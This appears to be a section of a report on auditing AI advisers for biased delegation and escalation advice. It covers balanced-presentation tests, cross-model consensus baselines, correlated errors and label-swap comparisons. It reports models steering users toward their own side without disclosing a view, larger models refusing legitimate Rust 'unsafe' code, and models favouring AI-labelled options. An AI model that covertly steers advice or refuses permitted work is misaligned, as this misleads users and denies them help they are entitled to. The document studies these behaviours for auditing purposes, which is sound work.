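Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly backed whatever the user already thought. Grok strongly supported users who shared its position and, on average, gave the others almost no support. It argued against cancelling student debt whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse was probably holding back strong positions, while Sonnet mostly had none.

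When users faced the decision themselves, ask influence fell by another half point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy.

The hypothetical replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same one. Users would often have had trouble noticing this, because 85% of all these critical replies did not mention that the model had a view. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok in 1%. A balanced tone can also be misleading. When users asked whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several, Sonnet offered to "pressure-test" whichever option the user leaned towards, but both replies favoured a single repository, by 2.0 and 2.5 points.

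An adviser can have little influence of its own and still give unbalanced answers. An adviser like Ministral would give the case for software to a manager who likes software, and the case for staff to one who doesn't. Its answers would be balanced on average, but neither manager would get a balanced answer. If both navies in a crisis lean toward firmness, the same adviser would encourage both to be firm.

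The questions closest to delegation advice are the 20 about trusting AI, such as whether to trust an AI over a confident friend when the two disagree. As in the general pattern, the models argued either side almost fully on request, then moved toward their own position when users wanted help thinking. This shift was smaller than on moral dilemmas and larger than on policy. The appendix charts these results, for about 19 questions per model, but does not tabulate each model's scores. Own influence also does not show which side a model favors. A score of 2 could come from a model that urges everyone to trust AI or from one that urges everyone not to, so an auditor looking for a lean toward delegation must also report which side each model chose.

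### What passing an advocacy test shows

A model that passes an advocacy test can set its position aside, but it may not do so when it gives advice. An auditor who used only the advocacy prompts would have given Grok and Muse the same grade.

Pradhan and colleagues found a likely reason in the three models whose internal activity they could examine. On policy questions, a simple classifier trained on Ministral's internal activity predicted which side the model would choose 88% of the time, against 53% by guessing, although Ministral's replies mostly followed the user. The researchers then altered that activity to push each model against its own side. In the hypothetical prompts, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's also reversed, while Muse's did not. In the advocacy prompts, the same push had almost no effect. A model's position seems to affect how it helps with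 a decision but not how it argues a side on request, so a test of those arguments cannot detect the effect.

Anthropic's test includes requests for analysis and opinions as well as persuasive essays, so this criticism is weaker than it may seem. But the test grades whether the two responses are of similar quality without first establishing which side the model would choose, so it cannot measure how far advice moves toward that side.

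The steering results have limits too. Pradhan and colleagues used one English template for each kind of prompt, always gave the user a leaning, and did not check the AI judges against human ratings. Some of their "contested" questions also look fairly settled, such as whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing, or whether an executive should secretly read a competitor's confidential plans. Sonnet advised against both, whichever way the user leaned. That counts as own influence, though most people would call it good advice.

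### When the evidence favours one option

A common complaint about balanced presentation is that it can make a clear choice look close. Suppose a manager is deciding whether software or staff should handle claims. The software gets 2% of claims wrong and staff get 14% wrong, the errors are equally serious, and the manager cares only about errors. Listing four reasons for each option would mislead the manager into thinking the options are closer than they are.

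Options presented with equal care may still not look equally good. A table that puts 2% next to 14% is fair to both but makes it obvious which is better. The no-verdict test is harder to defend in such cases, because it penalises the adviser for stating the conclusion. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that where the evidence shows high benefit and low risk, developers may openly promote the option, but should call the result a health promotion tool instead of a decision aid.

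OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic similarly wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The auditor therefore has to separate contested cases from settled ones before scoring, and balanced presentation offers no way to do that. The auditor could instead identify contested cases from an expert panel's "uncertain" ratings, or from an expected-value calculation whose answer changes within the plausible range of costs. Balance then serves as the baseline for the cases that the other methods leave unresolved.

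### When silence favours the status quo

A claims office that gets no recommendation will probably carry on as before, which is also a decision that benefits some people and harms others. An adviser that never makes a recommendation may therefore favour staff over software in practice.

The IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS Patient Decision Aid Checklist for Users* includes one item on listing the option of doing nothing and another on describing what happens without treatment. Abhyankar and colleagues add that an aid can explain the consequences of doing nothing without presenting it as a reasonable option.

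Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008), in *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?*, compared two versions of a video. In one, a health researcher explained why he had decided against screening and a doctor explained why he had chosen it. The 57 people who saw this version thought it slightly less slanted toward screening than the 49 who saw the version without the two men, but found it less clear. Interest in screening did not differ between the groups. In both, only 16% called the video balanced, perhaps because the evidence does favour screening. The researchers did not assign people at random, and 72% were already up to date with screening, so the study could easily have missed an effect on undecided people.

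Setting out the options without recommending one can still change decisions. Stacey and Volk report that fewer patients had hysterectomies and operations for slipped discs once they knew about the non-surgical options. But those patients could also ask a doctor, and under the IPDAS definition, decision aids are not meant to replace the consultation. A manager may be using a chatbot because there is nobody else to ask.

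A conditional recommendation would answer much of this objection. The adviser could tell the ministry to protest if its priority is protecting its sailors, and to send the destroyer if its priority is preventing another ramming. The ministry would still set its own priorities, and an auditor could check whether each recommended action fits the priority it is meant to serve.

### Who writes the menu

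Treating the options equally gives a result that depends on which options are listed. Suppose an auditor lists five replies to the ramming: do nothing, protest, send a destroyer, threaten to fire, or fire warning shots. The last three escalate. If the auditor takes an even spread across the list as the neutral rate, b is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and the "neutral" adviser recommends escalation in most crises.

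| Options on the list | Escalatory options | b from an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, protest, send a destroyer, threaten to fire, fire warning shots | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Do nothing, protest, use the navy | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Do nothing, protest, propose talks, ask a third country to mediate, send a destroyer | 1 of 5 | 20% |

If an adviser recommends escalation in 40% of crises, the same advice in the same crises is 20 points too cautious by the first list, about 7 points too aggressive by the second and 20 points too aggressive by the third.

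The effect would be just as large on a published test. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, two of the five options are nuclear, so an even spread would set the baseline b at 40%. Even GLM, which had the highest nuclear rate at 23%, would appear 17 points too cautious. Jensen and colleagues do not make this comparison.

Supporters of balanced presentation can object that they want every option described with equal care and none recommended, not an even spread of recommendations. The 60% figure then no longer applies, but the choice of options can still influence the reader. If every option on the first list gets a paragraph, three of the five paragraphs describe ways to escalate, and a minister may conclude that most serious replies involve force.

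There is little evidence on how much the number of options affects people's choices. In *The effect of offering different numbers of colorectal cancer screening test options* (2008), Griffith, Lewis and colleagues randomly assigned 62 adults to a decision aid with either five screening tests or two. Of those who saw five tests, 46% chose colonoscopy, compared with 68% of those who saw two. With so few people, the difference could be chance (p = 0.11), and it almost disappeared once participants had to assume that they would pay part of the cost (42% against 41%). The number of options may matter less when people can see what each would cost them.

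Published decision aids often leave out options. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, examined 20 from an approved list and found that 12 did not discuss some branches of the decision. Many offered two options when the real range was wider, or grouped several different courses of action under "do not do". An AI adviser could likewise offer a claims manager only "automate" and "don't automate", leaving out software with human checks.

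An auditor can ask the principal, or a panel with mixed views, to agree on the list of options before testing begins, and then repeat the test with similar options merged or split. If the verdict changes, it reflects how the options were divided rather than how the adviser treats them. Letting the adviser write its own list for some cases also helps, because the auditor can check what is missing. An adviser that offers the ministry three ways to use force and no way to negotiate has leaned toward escalation, even if it describes all three fairly.

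## Cross-model consensus: what other AI systems advise

A cross-model consensus uses the other models' choices as the baseline. This avoids part of the menu problem, because every system chooses from the same list. In the nuclear benchmark, GLM looked too cautious compared with an even spread of the options, yet it chose nuclear options more often than any other model tested.

This baseline takes less work to build than one based on human experts. The Taiwan Strait wargame needed more than 200 experts, whereas Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Another auditor can rerun the same prompts and add a new model soon after its release, without reconvening a panel. Auditors don't have to agree on the right reply to a ramming before they start, and they can quickly spot a model that recommends force far more often than the others.

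The consensus among other chatbots is also a fair guide to the advice many principals would otherwise get. A claims manager who gives up on one chatbot, for example, will probably try another.

### Computing the typical answer

The auditor puts each case to each model many times, because a model can answer the same question differently on each run. Five runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer to a single case. A model that recommends force 20% of the time has a 33% chance of never doing so in five runs (0.8⁵), but only about a 1% chance in twenty.

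For each case, the auditor then takes the median of the models' rates, which one extreme model can't move far. The average of these medians across all cases is b. The auditor excludes the audited model from the calculation, since including it would pull b toward its own rate.

A cross-model baseline should count all models from one developer as one. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Suppose that in some crisis the Anthropic models each recommend force 10% of the time, the OpenAI models 12%, Google's 30% and xAI's 34%. The median of the twelve models is 12%, but the median of the four developers is 21%. An auditor judging one of the Anthropic models should leave all five out of the baseline. Otherwise the model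 will look typical mainly because it resembles the other four.

Taking the median case by case can produce a surprisingly low baseline when a recommendation is rare. Suppose three models each recommend force in one crisis out of three, but each picks a different crisis. Each model's rate is 33%, but the median in every crisis is zero, so b is also zero. A fourth model that recommends force in one crisis would then have an excess of 33 points. Reporting the median of the models' overall rates alongside b would show that the fourth model recommends force no more often than the others.

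### Eight models on nuclear policy

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests AI models. Its 151 scenarios cover escalation, arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes and whether a state should seek nuclear weapons itself, with 25 on each of the last three topics. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by placing different states in the scenarios and adding sentences to the text. The instructions described each model as an adviser on nuclear decisions, so the answers are recommendations, unlike the moves in most crisis simulations.

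Each of the eight models has a different developer, so no developer is counted twice. Jensen and colleagues published rates for each model but did not calculate a consensus. The table uses those rates to compare each model's overall rate of nuclear threats and strikes with the median for the other seven.

| Model | Nuclear rate | Median of the other seven | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 22.9% | 13.2% | +9.7 |
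| DeepSeek | 20.3% | 13.2% | +7.1 |
| Qwen | 15.5% | 13.2% | +2.3 |
| GPT | 15.1% | 13.2% | +1.9 |
| Gemini | 13.2% | 15.1% | −1.9 |
| Claude | 9.9% | 15.1% | −5.2 |
| Llama | 9.7% | 15.1% | −5.4 |
| ERNIE | 8.3% | 15.1% | −6.8 |

With a tolerance of 5 points in either direction, only three of the eight models pass. The models' rates are too spread out for "typical" to mean much at that tolerance. Leaving the audited model out of the baseline also exaggerates small differences near the middle. GPT's rate is 1.9 points above Gemini's, but their excesses are 3.8 points apart, because each model's rate is the other's baseline.

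The overall figures don't show how a model's difference from the group varies with the deciding state. When the United States is deciding, GLM chooses nuclear options in 12.6% of answers, compared with a median of 9.8% for the other models. When North Korea is deciding, GLM's rate is 55.0% and the median is 30.2%. When Israel is deciding, GLM is slightly below the median. A ministry in Washington and one in Seoul trying to anticipate Pyongyang would therefore have very different reasons to care that GLM is an outlier.

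Whether a model counts as an outlier can depend on the wording and subject of the scenarios. On the plain scenarios, DeepSeek's nuclear rate is 15.8%, which is 2.9 points above the median of the other models. When the text describes a threat to the state's survival and mentions a strategic nuclear strike as an option, DeepSeek's rate rises to 24.0%. The median barely changes, so DeepSeek is then 10.8 points above it. Gemini is close to the median on escalation, but it advises against cooperating on arms control in 69% of answers, about 17 points above the median of the others.

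Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, the same model gave a nuclear answer to a prompt on some runs and a non-nuclear answer on others. Such prompts account for 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers, and so for most of its high nuclear rate. An auditor can average out this instability over thousands of runs, but a ministry that asks once about a crisis sees only one of the answers the model might give.

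The fixed options may also have created some of the agreement. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, but the original options were only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", so a consensus on either would misdescribe what those models would have advised.

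Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns that the benchmark can't determine whether advice varies by country because the models are biased or because the scenarios legitimately differ. Some states threaten early nuclear use, for example, so the variation may be sound.

The same two organisations had run a similar test a year earlier. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. That study also had no right answers to compare with, but it called differences between countries "biases", a word the later study does not use.

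### What a shared lean hides

A baseline built from other models, like one built from a hawkish panel, cannot reveal errors that the adviser shares with it. If ten models each recommend force 10 percentage points too often, all ten have an excess of zero when measured against one another. An eleventh model that recommends force at the right rate will appear 10 points too cautious against that baseline.

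The algebra shows why more models don't help. Let t be the right rate, s the lean that all the models share, and d the audited model's own additional lean. If m is the median additional lean of the others, then:

r = t + s + d

b = t + s + m

excess = r − b = d − m

The shared lean s cancels out, however large it is. Models may well share a lean when they give delegation advice, since Trabelsi and colleagues found that all eleven models they tested erred in AI's favour when estimating salaries.

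A consensus baseline may be misleading for escalation advice to North Korea. Seven of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark choose nuclear options most often when North Korea is the deciding state. Claude is the exception, at 13.8%, while the median of the others is 33.2%. If the consensus is the baseline, Claude is about 19 points too restrained. But the rates don't show whether the seven models absorbed the same news coverage of North Korean threats, in which case Claude is giving the better advice, or are right that North Korea's position makes nuclear threats more useful to it.

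### How often models err together

Researchers can measure shared error directly on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

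Models agreed more when they came from the same company, but also when they were more accurate, even if their makers were unrelated. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An auditor who groups models by developer would count such a pair as two separate opinions.

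Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so raw agreement overstates how similar their mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree 91% of the time instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

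Work from 2026 suggests how few independent opinions a group may contain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors, then:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

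The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, which is good evidence about sentences but still leaves about one in eleven wrong.

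Choosing models from different developers may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across all the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different developers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

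Adding weaker models made the consensus more independent. The correlation between a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones, and a ministry may not care what less accurate models would recommend.

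*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The researchers ask two models about a statement and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. An auditor could ask several advisers whether a claims office should hand its claims to software and, in a separate conversation, whether it should leave them all with staff. Advisers that say yes to both have contradicted themselves. The check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. It misses the rest because models that consistently prefer the wrong option never contradict themselves.

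All of these tests use questions with an accepted answer, and shared mistakes on them do not prove that the models' advice leans the same way. The nuclear benchmark gives some evidence of independence, because 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. But those differences are in d and are not evidence about s. On whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, no pair differed significantly, and every model advised against it in at least about 99% of answers. That agreement could come from good judgement, similar training or the prompts, which always included an official's opinion, such as a concern that the plan would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

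### A baseline that moves

The consensus among AI systems changes when developers replace their models. Suppose an adviser recommends automation to 60% of claims offices, and the median for its peers is 58%. A year later, the peers' new versions have a median of 50%. The adviser's excess over the median has grown from 2 points to 10, though its advice has not changed and claims software may not have either.

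The two CSIS and Scale AI benchmarks may show how much a consensus among models can change. In the 2025 benchmark, models often recommended less escalation for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, the average nuclear rate was lowest for the United States, at 9.6%, compared with 16.9% for Russia. The 2026 benchmark used different scenarios and concerned nuclear options, so the models may have changed less than these results suggest.

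An auditor can freeze the comparison group by naming exact versions, as Jensen and colleagues do. A frozen group makes results comparable from year to year, but it goes out of date. By the time the benchmark appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had already released newer models than the GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it included. Developers may also withdraw old versions, so auditors can't test them on new cases. If an adviser's excess delegation or escalation grows, running a frozen group and a current one on the same cases would show whether the adviser or its peers had changed.

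Developers can change the baseline too. If regulators faulted any model far from the median, the easiest way to pass would be for developers to train their models to give similar advice. Every model would then pass, whether or not the advice had improved.

### Ranking without certifying

Even granting these objections, consensus can still be used to rank models, because the lean they share cancels out when they are compared. GLM recommends nuclear options nearly 15 points more often than ERNIE in the same scenarios, whatever the right rate is. A ministry would need another baseline to decide whether to use either model, but not to choose the less nuclear-prone of the two.

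Comparing models' answers can also help people choose which cases to review. Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that forced models to trade one value against another. When a single model differed sharply from the rest, the cause was sometimes clear misalignment. Wide disagreement was also a sign of a difficult case. All five OpenAI models broke the company's published rules in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least, as judged by a majority of three AI graders.

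When models disagree, a reviewer still has to work out which are right. When a user asked for code using "unsafe", a legitimate feature of the Rust programming language, larger models refused and smaller ones correctly helped, so deferring to the more capable models would have been a mistake. Agreement among models doesn't prove them right either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Many people would think the refusal sensible, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a breach of OpenAI's rule about presenting any point of view.

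To estimate the shared lean, the auditor needs some answers from outside the group of models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 crises and asks an expert panel about a random 100 of them. If the panel recommends force in 22% and the models' median is 30%, the estimated shared lean is 8 points. When the auditor subtracts this from the consensus on the other 900, an adviser that recommends force at the models' typical rate has an excess of 8 points instead of zero. Any bias in the panel carries over into the estimate, so if the experts are 5 points too hawkish, the models' real shared lean is 13 points.

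## Matched comparisons: changing only the label

An auditor can test whether an adviser treats an option differently just because it is labeled "AI", even without trusted expert answers or a way to say how much delegation is right. Suppose the auditor tells a chatbot that a service would assess water damage for a fixed fee and get 10% of claims wrong. The chatbot recommends the service when the auditor calls it an AI system, but not when the auditor calls it a firm of assessors. Unless using the service and not using it are equally good choices, the two answers can't both be right on the stated facts.

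Automation enthusiasts and sceptics can both accept this test, because they don't have to agree on how many offices should automate. The test can also detect a bias that all models share, because it compares each model only with itself.

Let t be the right rate of handing work over on the stated facts, g the adviser's general lean toward handing work over, and ℓ the effect of the label "AI". Then:

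r = t + g + ℓ (AI version)

b = t + g (other version)

excess = r − b = ℓ

When only the label changes, an auditor can compare the AI's advice across labels without knowing how often it should delegate or escalate. The comparison can't detect a general lean toward either, because that lean affects the advice equally under every label.

### Building the pairs

The auditor writes each case once, makes two copies that differ only in the label, and puts them to the adviser in separate conversations, so that neither answer affects the other. Suppose 100 pairs give these results:

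| | Firm version: hand over | Firm version: keep staff |
|---|---|---|
| **AI version: hand over** | 45 | 17 |
| **AI version: keep staff** | 5 | 33 |

The adviser recommends handing over the work in 62 AI versions and 50 firm versions, an excess of 12 percentage points. The answer changed in 22 pairs, with the adviser recommending the handover only in the AI version in 17 of them and only in the firm version in 5. If the label had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

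If the adviser sees both options in one prompt, their order matters as well. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that search for products, hotels and research papers. They showed each list of results in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position. With two options, the auditor needs four versions, so that each description carries the AI label once in first place and once in second. Bo and colleagues also randomised the order of human and algorithm in their betting test.

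The auditor also needs to test paraphrases that keep the label and meaning the same, because a model may change its answer when any word changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They also reanalysed a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect clearly larger than that of rewording, and none of the five involved gender.

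The placebo should change about as much text as the label does, because Yang and colleagues found that heavier paraphrasing changed more answers. For the claims office, the auditor might replace "AI system" with "AI tool". If that changes 20 answers in 100, the number of changes in the table, 22, is unremarkable. Their direction still matters, because changes caused by random sensitivity to wording should split about evenly between the two directions.

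Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked models whether each person was a professor or a nurse, one model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after rewording. But making the person female consistently cut the odds it gave to "professor" by about two-fifths. The model usually gave one answer such a high probability that this shift did not change its choice. An auditor who can see a model's probabilities should compare those as well as its final answers.

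### From recommendation lists to job titles

Trabelsi and colleagues tested whether eleven models favour AI as a field, using increasingly narrow comparisons. They began with 100 requests, each for five ranked recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, with an average rank of 1.2 when it appeared. It was in nearly every list about study or start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

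These figures measure only AI's prominence, since nobody knows how often it should appear on such a list. The prompts' wording may also have raised the figures, because every prompt asked for the "top", "best" or most promising current options. Trabelsi and colleagues cite concurrent work that found such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

They used salaries because the models' estimates could be checked against recorded pay. They took 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles from US visa applications and matched them with 1,002 jobs without such titles on year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. Across the eleven models, the difference ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

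Two matched jobs can still differ in ways the records don't show, so Trabelsi and colleagues next changed only the title. They took 495 pairs of one AI job and one other job, and had the models estimate the pay for each job under both titles. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average, while recorded pay was only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs. Estimates under the AI title were therefore about 7.3% higher than the recorded premium would support (1.102 / 1.027).

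The experiment is strong evidence that the job title changes the estimate, but weaker evidence that the whole excess is a mistake. The recorded figure is the "prevailing wage", the going rate for similar work in the area. If employers pay AI specialists more than the going rate, the true premium is above 2.7%. The models also were not given the wage level used for matching, which reflects how much experience a job requires. If AI job titles usually go with more senior jobs, a higher estimate was partly reasonable. Comparing the salaries employers actually paid, across jobs that match on the information the models had, would show how much of the excess remains.

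Favouring AI jobs might also just be favouring high technology. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore compared AI degree programmes only with neighbouring computing programmes, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The models predicted how many degrees and certificates a programme awarded in a year, given the previous year's number and details of the institution. The ratio of predicted to actual awards was 28% higher for AI programmes. (They added one to both numbers, because about a third of the programmes awarded none that year.)

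The gap was 37% against general computing programmes and 39% against computer science alone, so a bias towards computing in general doesn't explain it. The age of the programmes may explain part of it. AI programmes were more likely to have no record from the year before, and among programmes with such a record, the gap fell to 15%, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Overestimating the number of graduates also doesn't clearly favour AI, since a student might read it as a sign of more competition for jobs.

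These experiments give good reason to suspect that models overrate things labelled "AI". But none of them tested advice on whether to hand a task to an AI system, and an adviser could be too optimistic about AI careers while still giving sensible advice about claims software.

### Choosing between a human and an AI worker

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, come closer to delegation advice. They had 800 people and 21 models act as managers who assign projects to a human or an AI worker. The managers knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their other work. In the first of two experiments, the researchers modelled the choices as:

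log-odds of choosing the human = β₀ + β₁ × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + β₂ × enjoyment

People weighed one percentage point of accuracy the same as about 3.5 points of enjoyment. Even when the AI was 5 points more accurate at a project, they would on average give it to the human if the human would enjoy it at least 17 points more than their other work. Of the 21 models, 13 weighed accuracy against enjoyment significantly differently from people, and 8 of those gave enjoyment less weight than people did.

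β₀ measures the effect of the label, which is the manager's preference when the workers are equally accurate and enjoyment is neutral. Dividing β₀ by β₁ converts that preference to points of accuracy. If β₀ were −0.18 and β₁ were 0.09, for example, the label "AI" would be worth as much to the manager as 2 extra points of accuracy. This unit is useful for an audit because a claims manager can compare it directly with the error rates of software and staff.

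The stakes also affected the choices, especially those made by models. In the second experiment, most models gave enjoyment more weight than people did when the stakes were low, and less when they were high. Five models never put enjoyment ahead of accuracy in high-stakes projects. An audit that used only routine claims could therefore find that a model leans toward people, even if it considers only accuracy when a claim is large. The pairs should include both routine and large claims.

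A label can also lead a model to choose a worse option. Song and colleagues tested pairs of search results in which one result met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the model selected only one result, it chose the worse one 68% of the time if that result came from a website it generally favoured and the better one came from a website it avoided. With the websites reversed, the figure was 2%. The results also differed in content, but relabelling identical items raised their selection rate too. An auditor of delegation advice could copy this test by giving the AI system a slightly worse record than the assessors, then reversing the records. If the adviser follows the better record in only one of the two versions, the label is outweighing the evidence.

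### Swapping the rivals

For escalation advice, the labels are the names of the two states. In one version, country B's warship has rammed country A's patrol boat, and A's ministry asks for advice. In the other, the countries swap roles. If the adviser recommends force to A in 40% of such crises and to B in 25%, swapping the names changes the rate by 15 percentage points.

That swap changes both the state receiving the advice and its opponent, so the adviser might be bolder on A's behalf or more hostile to B. Replacing B with an invented country helps separate these explanations. If the adviser then recommends force to A in only 26% of crises, most of the difference depends on B being the rival.

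Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, ran a close equivalent of this comparison for legal analysis. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one state commits a violation against another, such as a war crime, and swapped the names of the aggressor and the target. Seven models classified the act under the law, rated its severity and defended each side. An AI judge, which was shown each pair of answers in both orders, scored how unevenly the models treated the two versions on a scale from 0 to 15.

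Every model was less even-handed about states in conflict or tension, such as China and Taiwan, than about invented countries or pairs like France and Germany, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Rewording the opening sentence also made answers uneven, but swapping rival states added 1.24 points to that unevenness, compared with 0.57 for the control pairs. Models therefore seem to respond to the names of rivals, beyond their general inconsistency. The score doesn't measure whether they would recommend more force against one rival than another, so an audit of escalation advice would have to count recommendations.

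Matched comparisons should use invented incidents. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models real historical disputes and each country's view of them, then swapped the country names on the two views. In disputes between the United States and China, the swap raised the share of answers that called both views wrong from 26% to 76% for one model and from zero to 67% for another. Rejecting both may have been sensible, because the swap assigned each country a position it never held. Abboud and colleagues avoided real events by setting their scenarios in the future with made-up place names, but one model still rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22% of the pairs involving rivals.

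### When the label carries information

A label can change what a reader believes about details the case leaves out. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that calling a country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Two versions of a case are information equivalent only if changing the label doesn't change such background beliefs.

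The labels "AI system" and "firm of assessors" probably fail that condition. An adviser might infer that a policyholder can question an assessor but not the software, or that the software will repeat the same mistake across thousands of claims. In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, only the human could enjoy the work. Advice that differs because of such facts may be sound.

The auditor can write the missing facts into both versions. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information reduced the models' preference for particular websites, which suggests that the models had partly been using the websites' names to fill gaps. If the 12-point difference in the claims example disappears once both versions describe the appeals process and the pattern of errors, the AI was probably inferring those facts from the label. Some facts won't fit both versions, though. For example, a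 firm of assessors couldn't plausibly handle 10,000 claims an hour.

Whether the adviser's guesses were right is a question about the world. Suppose AI vendors' advertised error rates hold up in use more often than assessors' do. Given identical brochures, handing over the work might then pay in 48% of cases for AI and 45% for the firm. The auditor should subtract that real difference:

unexplained excess = (62 − 50) − (48 − 45) = 9 points

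The salary experiment made the same kind of correction using the recorded pay premium. For a crisis, the equivalent evidence is each rival's forces and its behavior after earlier incidents. Jensen and colleagues accept that differences in nuclear advice between states may be strategically appropriate, but substituting one state for another does not show whether they are.

### Compared with which alternative?

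The result also depends on what the auditor calls the other option. Suppose the adviser recommends handing over the work in 62% of AI versions, and the auditor tries three other labels on the same cases:

| Other label | Hand-over rate | Excess for "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Firm of assessors | 50% | +12 points |
| Newly hired team | 55% | +7 points |
| Standard software package | 64% | −2 points |

An auditor would report a lean toward AI using only the first label, and almost none using only the last. Both reports would be correct about what they measured, because the adviser in this example favours software over people, whether or not the software is AI.

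Song and colleagues had the same problem with websites, since a website can look popular just because it mostly competes with unpopular ones. They used a statistical model that rates every website on one scale and accounts for which others it competed against. An auditor could rate several labels the same way, but the ratings would still be relative to the labels in the test.

To choose among the labels, the auditor needs evidence about what principals would otherwise do. If most claims offices that ask about AI would otherwise keep their own staff, the auditor learns little about how the advice affects them by comparing AI with a standard software package. The auditor could survey offices before the test and weight each comparison by how common that alternative is. However, the software package is the better comparison for testing whether the word "AI" itself has an effect, because it differs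 less from AI.

### Equal treatment can still be bad advice

An adviser that tells nearly everyone to hand over their work will pass a matched comparison, as would a model that recommended that both navies use force. Suppose outside help would benefit 45 of 100 offices, whoever provides it, and the adviser recommends it to 90 in both versions. The excess is zero, although the adviser recommends handing over the work twice as often as it should.

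A model that refuses to answer can look even-handed. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for uneven treatment of rivals in the tests by Abboud and colleagues, partly because it often refused both versions of a scenario. An average can also hide unequal treatment. If an adviser favours AI for measuring damp patches and disfavours it by the same amount for judging honesty, the two differences cancel in the average, so the auditor should report them separately.

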